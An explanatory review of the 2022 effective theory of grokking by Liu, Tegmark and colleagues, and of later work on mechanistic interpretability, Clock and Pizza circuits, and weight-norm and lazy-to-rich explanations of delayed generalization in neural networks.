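# The 2022 Effective Theory of Grokking by Liu, Nolte, Tegmark and Colleagues, and What Later Research Made of It

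## What did the 2022 theory of grokking claim?

Grokking is when a neural network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The network first learns to answer every training example while failing on almost everything else. Many thousands of steps later, with no new data, it begins to get unseen examples right as well. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022. That May, six physicists at MIT published a theory linking the delayed generalization to how a network arranges its inputs internally.

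A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the error on the training examples. Researchers hold some examples back as a validation set to test whether the network has learned the rule behind the examples or only memorized them. Training and validation accuracy normally rise roughly together. If the training error keeps falling while the validation error grows, the network is overfitting, and the usual advice is to stop training.

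### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in the missing cells of operation tables. A typical table was for modular addition, where two numbers are added and the result is the remainder after division by p. On a clock face, for example, p is 12 and 11 + 2 gives 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

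Their best-known run used division modulo 97 as the task, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The team had found the effect by accident when someone went on vacation and forgot to switch off a training run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024).

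On a task that combines permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the table in training, removing one more percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent, while the time to fit the training data hardly changed. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters, more than halved the data a network needed compared with most other interventions. They left weight decay out of the million-step run to show how late generalization can start. When they plotted the output layer of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle.

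### Three questions and a toy model

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, asked how networks generalize on these tasks, why training time grows without limit as the amount of data shrinks toward a critical size, and under what conditions generalization comes late. They argued that a network generalizes by learning a structured representation, an arrangement of its internal symbols that mirrors the task. The critical training size is then the least data that can determine such an arrangement. They attributed the delay to poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter fixes before training, and held that better settings remove it.

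To get anywhere with mathematics they needed something simpler than a transformer. Their toy model gives each number a an embedding $E_a$, a learned vector that stands for the number inside the network. To answer a + b, the model adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that turns a point in embedding space into an answer:

$$(a, b) \mapsto \mathrm{Dec}(E_a + E_b)$$

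Training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. The task is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to p − 1, without wrap-around, and a + b counts as the same example as b + a, so there are p(p + 1)/2 examples. One of the networks in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) still sums two embeddings in this way before its later layers.

Building addition into the model restricts it less than it may seem to. Liu and colleagues point to a theorem that any function of two inputs that ignores their order can be written as a decoder applied to a sum of embeddings. Multiplication is an example, since adding logarithms and then exponentiating gives the product.

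### Parallelograms

The decoder sees only the sum of the two embeddings. Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set, that 5 + 9 is not, and that the embeddings satisfy

$$E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$$

The decoder then receives the same point for both sums. It has learned to output 14 at that point, so it also outputs 14 for 5 + 9, which was not in its training data. The four embeddings form a parallelogram, and the toy model generalizes by forming parallelograms like this one.

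Correct addition permits a parallelogram for every set of four numbers with i + j = m + n. The representation quality index, or RQI, is the fraction of these parallelograms that the embeddings form, within a small tolerance. Random embeddings score 0, and embeddings spaced evenly along a straight line, $E_k = a + kb$, score 1. Two networks trained with p = 11 both fit the training data perfectly, but the one with an RQI of 0 had a validation accuracy of 0.1, while the one with an RQI of 0.6 reached 0.9.

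Liu and colleagues explain why the parallelograms form by assuming an ideal model, which has zero training loss and a decoder that never maps two different points to the same answer. If two sums in the training set have the same answer, the decoder must give that answer for both, so both sums must land on the same point. Each such pair therefore imposes one equation on the embeddings.

The numbers 0 to 3 are enough to see the whole mechanism. They give ten possible sums. Let the training set be 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3, 1 + 2 and 2 + 2. The sums 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 share the answer 2, and 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 share the answer 3, which yields

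$$E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, \qquad E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2$$

The left-hand equation means that $E_1$ lies halfway between $E_0$ and $E_2$. The right-hand equation puts $E_3$ one step beyond $E_2$, so all four embeddings are evenly spaced on a line. The sum 1 + 3 was not in the training data, but $E_1 + E_3$ equals $2E_2$, which the decoder learned to map to 4 from the example 2 + 2 = 4. The model therefore answers 4.

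Without 1 + 2 in the training set, only $E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1$ remains, and $E_3$ can take any value. The model may still fit all its training data, but nothing now guarantees a correct answer to 1 + 2 or 1 + 3. The RQI can drop to one third, because only one of the three permissible parallelograms is certain.

Even with a perfect line, the model gets only six of the ten sums right, five that it saw in training and one that it did not. The other four sums have the answers 0, 1, 5 and 6. Each of these answers comes from only one sum, and that sum is not in the training set, so the decoder has never learned to produce the answer. In the version of the task where every answer is a random vector, it could not extrapolate to these answers either.

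### The effective loss and the third eigenvalue

These equations say where the embeddings must end up. They give no time. For that Liu and colleagues built an effective theory in the physicist's sense, a simplified model that describes how the embeddings move without modeling the decoder. It replaces the real training loss with

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ell_0}{Z_0}$$

where $\ell_0$ is the average of $|E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n|^2$ over all pairs of training sums with equal answers, and $Z_0 = \sum_k |E_k|^2$ measures the overall spread of the embeddings. The loss is zero when every required parallelogram has closed. Dividing by $Z_0$ blocks the cheap solution in which all the embeddings shrink to nothing, and one can prove that $Z_0$ stays constant as the embeddings slide downhill.

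Liu and colleagues give some justification for the replacement. They show that when a linear decoder changes very slowly, ordinary training makes two sums with the same label attract each other with a force proportional to their distance, as if a spring joined them. Adding up the energies of these springs gives $\ell_0$.

A system of springs has a standard solution. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_0$, divided by $Z_0$, and R for the list of embeddings. Then, at least once the embeddings are near their final arrangement,

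$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -HR$$

Any starting arrangement is a mixture of fixed patterns, the eigenvectors of H, and each pattern fades as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue. The two smallest eigenvalues are always zero, and their patterns shift or stretch the whole line without disturbing its even spacing. Every other pattern is a departure from the evenly spaced line and must fade before the structure is complete. The slowest to fade has the third-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_3$, so the time to reach the line is proportional to $1/\lambda_3$. Liu and colleagues call $\lambda_3$ the grokking rate.

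In the small example, the full training set gives a positive $\lambda_3$. Removing 1 + 2 leaves only one equation for four embeddings, so three eigenvalues, including $\lambda_3$, are zero and the predicted time is infinite. Adding 1 + 3 to the original five sums raises $\lambda_3$ by about 45 percent and cuts the predicted time by roughly 30 percent. The original sums already determined the line, but the extra one strengthens the pull toward it. The theory therefore uses $\lambda_3$ to explain both the critical training set size and the slow training just above it.

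### How well the predictions fit

For p = 10 there are 55 sums. Determining ten embeddings up to two remaining degrees of freedom takes eight independent equations, and the theory predicts that a random training set is likely to supply them at a training fraction of about 0.4, or 22 sums. Liu and colleagues then trained real networks and counted the steps until the RQI passed 0.95. The transition also appeared near 0.4. Above that fraction, networks with more data reached the threshold sooner, as $1/\lambda_3$ predicts, though the match in training time is qualitative. The paths of the individual embeddings also look alike in theory and experiment, and in both the embeddings settle into the line after about three times the basic timescale.

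Accuracy computed from the parallelograms alone also agreed well with measured accuracy. This setup favored the theory, because the embeddings were single numbers and the addition was built in, which left the network few other ways to generalize. Liu and colleagues note that a network with many-dimensional embeddings could keep a perfect line in one dimension and noise in the rest. Its RQI would be near 0, but it could still generalize because the decoder ignores the noise. They also tested permutations of three objects, where the order of composition matters, using matrices in place of vectors. The transition came near 0.5, and the parallelograms gave only a lower bound on accuracy, so some of the generalization must have had another source.

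The test closest to the original discovery of grokking used a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, with 256-dimensional embeddings. After 1,000 steps, training accuracy was 1.0 and validation accuracy was 0.1, and a projection of the embeddings onto their two main directions of variation showed no order. At 20,000 steps, both accuracies were 1.0 and the numbers formed a circle, as expected when the number line wraps around. Projecting the random initial embeddings onto the final directions already revealed part of the circle. The test shows a correlation between the circle and generalization. Liu and colleagues concede that a projection can miss structure, so the disorder at step 1,000 is weaker evidence than the circle at step 20,000. Later work that reverse-engineered the algorithm addressed how the network uses the circle.

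### The delay

The effective theory contains no decoder, so it cannot predict when a network will fit its training data, or therefore how long the delay between fitting and generalizing will last. To study this delay, Liu and colleagues trained the toy model under many combinations of settings and sorted the outcomes into four phases.

| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
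|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Confusion | No | No | Does not apply |

The cut-offs are conventions, and a gap of 1,000 steps is far smaller than the one in the division run. But the cut-offs make it possible to draw phase diagrams, which are maps with one setting along each axis. The training sets for addition held 45 of the 55 sums, about twice the critical number, so a shortage of data probably didn't cause the failures.

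Liu and colleagues argued that the phase depends on a competition between the embeddings and the decoder, which learn at the same time but at their own rates. If the decoder is fast and the embeddings are slow, the model memorizes: the decoder learns the right answer for each training sum wherever that sum lies in the embedding space, the loss vanishes, and little is left to push the embeddings into order. With a very slow decoder and fast embeddings, the model generalizes, but late, because the decoder takes a long time to train. Comprehension requires embeddings that learn faster than the decoder, but not by too much. When the researchers varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, grokking filled a strip between comprehension and memorization, and they concluded that it is an undesirable phase caused by bad tuning. Starting the embeddings closer together and using more examples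 per training step both helped.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues demonstrated the competition with the numbers 0 to 3. They trained networks on all six sums whose answers are 2, 3 or 4, which in theory is more than enough to force the line. The networks often failed to form it. Depending on the settings and the random start, they ended with every possible partial arrangement. They formed fewer parallelograms when the decoder's learning rate was ten times that of the embeddings than when it was a tenth.

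The transformer results fit the same account, with one discrepancy. Constraining the decoder with weight decay made the transformer generalize sooner, and with enough dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) it generalized in under 1,000 steps and the grokking disappeared. In the toy model, weight decay had not sped up generalization. The authors guessed that the number of embedding dimensions explains the difference, but did not pursue the question.

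They also produced grokking outside arithmetic, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. To do so, they had to cut the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and multiply the initial weights by 9. The network then fitted its training images quickly and improved on the validation images much later. They found all four phases again, using a lower validation accuracy threshold of 60 percent. Delayed generalization is therefore not limited to operation tables, although ordinary training on MNIST would not produce it.

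### How far the authors took it

Liu and colleagues claimed a working theory for the toy model and "preliminary evidence" for the transformer. They called it a conjecture that the same principles govern larger networks. By their own measurements, trained models are usually far from the ideal one, and for the effective theory they further assumed that the decoder moves in infinitesimally small steps. They also noted that the one-point-one-answer rule is doubtful for modular addition. There the decoder can divide the plane into slices like a pizza and give one answer throughout each slice, so two sums only need to land in the same slice, and an exact parallelogram is unnecessary. More broadly, they hoped for a statistical physics of deep learning that would link the small-scale motion of parameters to the behavior of whole models and make advanced AI systems more predictable.

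In his 2023 talk, Liu summarized the paper and listed why generalization comes so long after overfitting among the things still to understand. Later work looks at the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's parameters. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, and weight decay pushes it down at every step. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the weight norm. Other researchers think in terms of circuits, parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation. Liu's essay *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics* combines the two ideas, describing a memorizing circuit with a large weight norm and a generalizing circuit with a small one. A later account compares circuits by their efficiency, the size of the output score that each produces for a given weight norm.

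## Did reverse-engineering confirm that generalization comes from structured representations?

Reverse-engineering mostly confirmed that generalization comes from structured representations. But the structure forms well before the network generalizes, and the equations of the 2022 theory do not fit the circle that appears in modular addition. The MIT transformer's number embeddings lay on a circle once it generalized, but a plot of embeddings cannot show whether the network uses the circle to compute. Finding out required reverse-engineering the computation from the weights, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

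Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or full passes over the training data. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalized after around 10,000 epochs.

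### How the network adds

The network first turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. With k = 1, the numbers would go around the circle once, in order, like a clock face with 113 hours. With k = 14, each step of one covers 14/113 of a turn, so the numbers sit on the circle in a different order. In both cases, 113 steps make a whole number of turns, so numbers that differ by 113 get the same angle, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires. This network relied on the five "key frequencies" 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

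It then needs the angle of a + b, but it has only the cosines and sines of the two separate angles. Writing $\alpha$ for the angle of a and $\beta$ for the angle of b, two identities from school trigonometry give the answer:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The attention heads and the layer of neurons behind them compute these products. Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c, with its own angle $\gamma$, a score:

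$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

With one frequency, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer, but the next-best answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Adding the scores from five frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

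A formula can fit a network's output without describing how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they deleted or replaced parts of the computation and measured the change in loss. Deleting any one key frequency from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 percent. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent. The output weights used just ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and blocking those ten made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

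So the network does compute with its circles, which the MIT plot could only suggest. It has five circles, too many for a two-dimensional projection to show at once. After embedding its inputs, the network uses trigonometry, a step with no counterpart in the MIT toy model, which had addition built in.

### The structure comes first

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track how it formed during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly and indicate a jump in performance before it happens.

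Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant are kept in the output. It falls as the trigonometric circuit improves, even if other parts of the network still degrade the final answer. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network can produce the answers by memorization and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

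| Stage | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the usual training curves stay flat while the network gradually switches from recalling memorized answers to computing them with trigonometry, on the pairs it already gets right. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only in the cleanup stage, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorized solution.

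This corrects the 2022 paper's account of timing. Liu and colleagues wrote that generalization "coincides with the emergence of structure" in the embeddings, but in the reverse-engineered network the circuit had been forming for 8,000 epochs before test accuracy jumped. The two probably seemed to coincide because Liu and colleagues projected the embeddings onto the two directions of greatest variance, which before cleanup can show clutter instead of the circuit.

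Their own measurements also support this. The effective number of dimensions in the embeddings rose until the network generalized and then fell sharply, as expected if a cleanup were under way. They also projected embeddings from earlier in training onto the main directions of the finished network. The model was more accurate with these projections than with projections onto the directions along which the embeddings varied most at the time, so some of the useful structure was already there.

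The correction is about timing, and most of the delay still goes into building the structure. Both measures can be computed only after finding the key frequencies in the finished network. They explain the jump afterwards, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures cannot predict when it will come.

### Parallelograms on a circle

The effective theory itself does less well on this task. Its parallelogram condition requires any two sums with the same answer to land on the same point, which works for numbers on a line. The following check for numbers on a circle is not from the papers, but it needs only basic trigonometry.

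Take p = 11 and space the numbers evenly around a circle of radius 1. Adding two embeddings gives

$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\frac{\pi(a-b)}{11}\left(\cos\frac{\pi(a+b)}{11},\ \sin\frac{\pi(a+b)}{11}\right)$$

The pairs (2, 2), (0, 4) and (5, 10) all have the answer 4, the last after wrapping around. The sums for (2, 2) and (0, 4) lie in the same direction from the center, at distances of 2 and 0.83. The sum for (5, 10) lies 0.28 from the center on the opposite side. Sums for pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the center but can lie at different points on it, so the parallelogram condition fails.

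It fails for every such pair of sums. The sum of two points on a circle determines the two points unless they lie opposite each other, and no two numbers do when p is odd. So a perfect circle has a representation quality index of 0, the same as random embeddings.

No other arrangement rescues the condition. For any k, the pairs (k + 1, 0) and (k, 1) have the same answer, so the condition demands

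$$E_{k+1} - E_k = E_1 - E_0$$

Every step from one number to the next must be the same vector. Eleven steps lead back to the start, so eleven times that vector is zero, which means the vector is zero. All the embeddings therefore coincide, and the decoder receives the same input for every question.

The effective loss does not favor a circle either. Shifting all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same nonzero factor modulo 11, preserves which sums are equal. These operations can turn any pair of numbers into any other pair, so with the complete addition table the loss treats all pairs alike. For centered embeddings, it then depends only on their overall spread, which the theory divides out. Every centered arrangement therefore has the same effective loss, and minimizing that loss does not move the embeddings.

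In Appendix B of their paper, Liu and colleagues argued that their analysis of the toy setting applies to all Abelian groups, which are systems like modular addition where the order of the two inputs does not matter. Their argument shows that a decoder applied to a sum of embeddings can represent any such operation, but not that equal answers need equal sums. The claim about equal sums rests on the assumption that the decoder never gives the same answer at two different points. This assumption fails when the embeddings lie on a circle, because the decoder must then give the same answer at different points.

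Liu and colleagues came close to conceding this in their "pizza slice" caveat. They suggested a broader kind of parallelogram, with distances that depend on the decoder, which would preserve the idea but not the theory's quantitative predictions.

Structured representations would still let a model generalize to unseen pairs, but the theory derives its critical training size and grokking rate from straight-line distances. Those predictions hold for ordinary addition but have no basis yet for modular addition.

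### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which shares Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark with the 2022 team, compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had normal attention and added angles as Nanda's network did, a method the paper calls the Clock algorithm. The researchers fixed the attention in the other so that it always weighed both numbers equally. That network used what the paper calls the Pizza algorithm: it averaged the two embeddings and gave the answer for the slice where the midpoint fell. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

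A Pizza network should do poorly on pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is near the center, where the slices are narrow. The midpoint for 0 + 4, for example, is closer to the center than the midpoint for 2 + 2. The Pizza formula therefore multiplies the score by $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, the midpoint's distance from the center. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network and found that this formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. The network got only 32.8 percent of the sums right with one circle but 91.4 percent with three, because pairs that lie opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

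Zhong and colleagues described the Pizza algorithm as new, but a figure in the 2022 paper had already shown a circle cut into slices, with a caption on how to read off an answer at the midpoint. They also found networks whose embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, so a network can generalize without a circle, although circles are common.

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from 0 to 90, for example, by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a rough group of numbers that contains the answer, and across many neurons only the answer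 is in all the groups. They predicted that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and counts from networks of several designs fit that prediction well.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where the frequencies come from. Their two-layer networks add the two embeddings first, as the MIT toy model does. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and the one with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and comes to dominate. The task favors no frequency, so the random initialization determines which one dominates. The proof assumes small initial weights and a simplified neuron, but it explains how the circles form, which the effective theory does not do for this task.

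He and colleagues also show how individually unreliable neurons produce a correct answer together: most of their errors cancel. When an idealized network of this kind computes 3 + 8 modulo 23, its highest score is at 11, but the remaining errors create two false peaks, half as high, at 6 and 16, which are twice 3 and twice 8.

### What the two lines of work took from each other

Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an early version of the reverse-engineering in August 2022, three months after the MIT paper. They produced grokking by giving networks slightly more data than the minimum needed to generalize, and likened this to the MIT finding that grokking lies between comprehension and memorization. They also cited a projection by Eric Michaud, one of the MIT authors, in which part of the circle is visible before training begins. They thought this suggested that training strengthens useful directions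 already present by chance. He's team later proved something similar for simpler networks.

When Liu and colleagues revised their paper that October, they cited this write-up for describing the circuit and tracking its formation. In their 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues cite the MIT team for the phase diagrams and for the finding that networks with less weight decay take longer to generalize. They attribute that finding to the toy models, although the MIT team found it in the transformer. They do not use the effective theory.

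Nanda later wrote that the main achievement was to prove that mechanistic interpretability is possible at all, by recovering an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He thinks people overrate the algorithm itself and the explanation of grokking. He added that real models are far more complicated, and that his team did not fully understand some details of even this one.

Three of the MIT authors also studied embeddings in nuclear physics. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons, which the networks received as arbitrary symbols. The embeddings formed a helix. Stretching it shifted the predicted binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, by a constant amount, much like the volume term in a standard nuclear physics formula. Projections can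 create wave patterns that are not in the data, so they checked that a few main directions were enough to retain most of the network's accuracy. The helix recovered known physics, which made it possible to check the method.

### Changing the representation on purpose

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) measures the quality of a representation by the smallest number of random dimensions that keeps the different answers separable, which doesn't require knowing the network's algorithm. On modular addition and two other artificial tasks, the representations improved gradually. Depending on the task and network, 5 to 50 percent of their improvement on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the final layer was mainly fitting the training examples. The early, hidden progress that Nanda's team saw is therefore not limited to trigonometric circuits.

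*Two Speeds of Learning* found a different pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It used the same kind of setup as the 2022 paper, with a small training set and enlarged initial weights. The representations got worse before test accuracy rose, and the delay in generalization vanished under standard training. The MNIST result is therefore poor evidence that slow representation learning causes grokking in general.

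The evidence so far is observational. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) intervened on the representations of a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. He added a second loss that pulled together the internal representations of examples in the same group and pushed those of different groups apart. He grouped examples by the correct answer a + b, by the related but wrong quantity a − b, or at random. Each run had 50,000 epochs to generalize.

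| Groups imposed | Runs that generalized | Fastest run (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| By a + b | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| By a − b | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random | 0 of 20 | None |

Random groups blocked generalization completely. Groups based on a − b did little harm, probably because subtraction uses the same cosines and sines as addition. In a companion experiment, Howe grouped numbers by size, which periodic features cannot express, and only 1 run in 15 generalized. A network seems to need the right kind of features to generalize, and forcing it to build others can prevent this.

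Howe also concludes that the delay is the time it takes to form the right structure, but the evidence for this is weaker. Compared with ordinary training from the same random start, imposing the correct groups cut the time to generalize by a median of 20 percent at the strongest setting but lengthened it at the two weaker ones. Eight runs with imposed groups failed to generalize in time, while all ten runs with ordinary training succeeded. Howe attributes the failures to growth in the weight norm, a side effect of the extra loss. Holding the norm down made all ten runs generalize, at a median of 8.6 times the normal speed, but a lower norm shortens the delay by itself, so the structure cannot account for the whole speedup. In all 51 runs that generalized, with or without an imposed structure, the measures of representation changed before test accuracy did.

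## Does the size of the weights explain why generalization is delayed?

The size of the weights partly explains the delay. In many networks it strongly affects how long generalization takes. But some networks generalize late while their weights grow, and small weights do not guarantee that a network will generalize.

Ziming Liu and two of his co-authors on the May 2022 paper proposed the weight-norm explanation that October in *Omnigrok*. The May paper's effective theory had used the grokking rate $\lambda_3$ to predict how long a structured representation takes to form from the training data. *Omnigrok* instead tied the delay to the size of the weights and the strength of weight decay.

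### An L and a U

To isolate the effect of the weight norm, Liu and colleagues held it fixed during training by rescaling the weights after every step. They repeated this at many norms, which gave them two curves of loss against norm, one for the training examples and one for unseen test examples.

Plotted against weight norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and stays near zero above some norm. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near a norm $w_c$. Above $w_c$, the network finds solutions that fit the training data but generalize badly.

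Suppose a network starts to the right of $w_c$, with norm $w_0$. It quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The training loss is then almost flat, so it no longer moves the weights much, and only weight decay still acts. Weight decay of strength γ shrinks the norm in proportion to its current size:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\gamma w, \qquad w(t) = w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$$

Setting $w(t)$ equal to $w_c$ gives the delay:

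$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

If the network starts at twice the ideal norm, the logarithm is about 0.69. The delay is then about 23 time units for γ = 0.03 and 0.7 for γ = 1. If each training step shrinks the weights by γ times a learning rate of 0.0003, these delays are about 77,000 and 2,300 steps.

Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. The starting norm matters less because the delay grows with its logarithm. Starting at eight times the ideal norm instead of four makes the delay only 50% longer. Without weight decay or some other pressure toward smaller weights, the network never generalizes.

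### Producing grokking on purpose

Liu and colleagues first tested the formula on a small "student" network that learned to copy the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same design. The test loss was lowest near the standard starting norm. Students that started at twice that norm failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with γ = 0.03 and sooner with γ = 1. Students that started at half the standard norm generalized quickly at all three settings. For the large starting norm, weight decay did not affect how long students took to fit the training data, but the time they took to generalize was proportional to 1/γ.

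They then enlarged the starting weights on three standard datasets and cut the amount of training data.

| Task | Training examples | Starting norm, relative to standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a teacher network | 100 | 2 | Late generalization with γ = 0.03 |
| Recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | 9 | Test accuracy rises long after the network fits its training data |
| Classifying film reviews as positive or negative (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 | Fits within 100 steps, starts to generalize at about 1,000 |
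| Predicting how easily an electric field distorts a molecule (QM9) | 200 | 3 | Test loss drops sharply at about 10,000 steps |

The experiments on reviews and molecules are weaker evidence for the formula than the teacher-student experiment. The review network with enlarged weights had a weight decay of 1 and the ordinary one had none, so the two differed in weight decay as well as weight size. The molecule network had no weight decay, and the formula predicts an infinite delay in that case. Liu and colleagues inferred that the training procedure itself must have exerted some pressure on the weights.

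With plenty of data, the training and test curves for reviews and molecules had similar shapes, so grokking of this kind could not occur. The authors admitted that enlarging the weights "seems a bit artificial." Enlarging them also did not explain why Power's networks had grokked from ordinary starting weights.

### Why ordinary weights are too large for arithmetic

*Omnigrok* kept the central idea of the May paper, that a network generalizes by learning a structured representation. It added that a good representation needs a smaller weight norm than a bad one.

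Ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 involves 55 different pairs, ignoring order. If the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line, their sums land on only 19 points, one for each answer. If the embeddings are random, the decoder has to learn 55 separate points, which takes larger weights. A starting weight norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for evenly spaced ones.

Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing evenly spaced embeddings with random ones in different proportions, freezing the mixture and training only the decoder. At large weight norms, the training loss hardly depended on how random the embeddings were, but the test loss did strongly. A network that has memorized its examples therefore gets almost no push toward better embeddings.

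Weight decay changes this by shrinking the decoder until it can barely fit the data with messy embeddings. The training loss then begins to rise, and its gradient pushes the embeddings toward the line, where a smaller decoder is enough. The network moves along this edge, with weight decay shrinking the decoder and the training loss improving the embeddings, until it generalizes. The total time is

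$$t = \frac{L + h\tan\theta}{\eta_D\,\gamma}$$

where L is the reduction needed in the logarithm of the norm, h is the messiness to remove, θ describes the slope of the edge and $\eta_D$ is the decoder's learning rate. More training data makes θ smaller and the delay shorter.

A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 behaved much as this account predicts. Its norm rose while it memorized, then fell below the starting value as it generalized. The delay was proportional to 1/γ over roughly two orders of magnitude. When the norm started at 0.8 times its usual value and was held there, training and test accuracy rose almost together, and grokking nearly disappeared.

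*Omnigrok* combines three claims about the weight norm that later experiments have separated: that a network must shrink its weights to generalize late, that a suitable norm is sufficient for generalization, and that the norm determines when the network generalizes.

### Must the weights shrink?

The size of the weights does not necessarily explain the delay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using 90 percent of the pairs, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose. The same happened when they trained a network to compute the square of one hidden combination of its inputs.

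"Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" attributes the delay to a change in how the network learns. In "lazy" training, the weights move so little that the network keeps its initial features and only recombines them to fit the data. In "rich" training, the features change. A network groks if it first fits its examples lazily, with features poorly suited to the task, and later learns better ones. For the squaring task with D inputs, the network needs about D² examples to generalize with its initial features, but only about D with learned features. Between those two amounts, it can fit its data early but has to change its features to generalize.

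On this account, large starting weights cause grokking because they make training lazy. Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant, which also controls laziness but doesn't change the starting weights. Lowering the constant removed the delay in *Omnigrok*'s MNIST and teacher-student experiments, even though the starting weights were still enlarged.

This is good evidence that a large starting norm doesn't cause the delay by itself. Scale could still matter, because the constant changes the size of the output the same weights produce. The account is close to the May 2022 explanation, in which a fast decoder memorizes before slow embeddings can form a structure. Kumar and colleagues concede that a transformer trained with a more complex optimizer and weight decay soon left the lazy regime and still grokked, so the change from lazy to rich training is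 only one route to grokking.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports delayed generalization in models that are not neural networks. One was a linear regression trained on two points. Its inputs were one useful number and three misleading ones computed from it, and the starting weights heavily favored the misleading ones. The model fitted both points by around epoch 20 but did much worse on validation data until after epoch 1,000.

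Linear regression can grok even though it has no embeddings to rearrange, so learning a representation can't be necessary for every case of grokking. But the example needed very particular starting weights, and it is weak evidence about why transformers grok on arithmetic.

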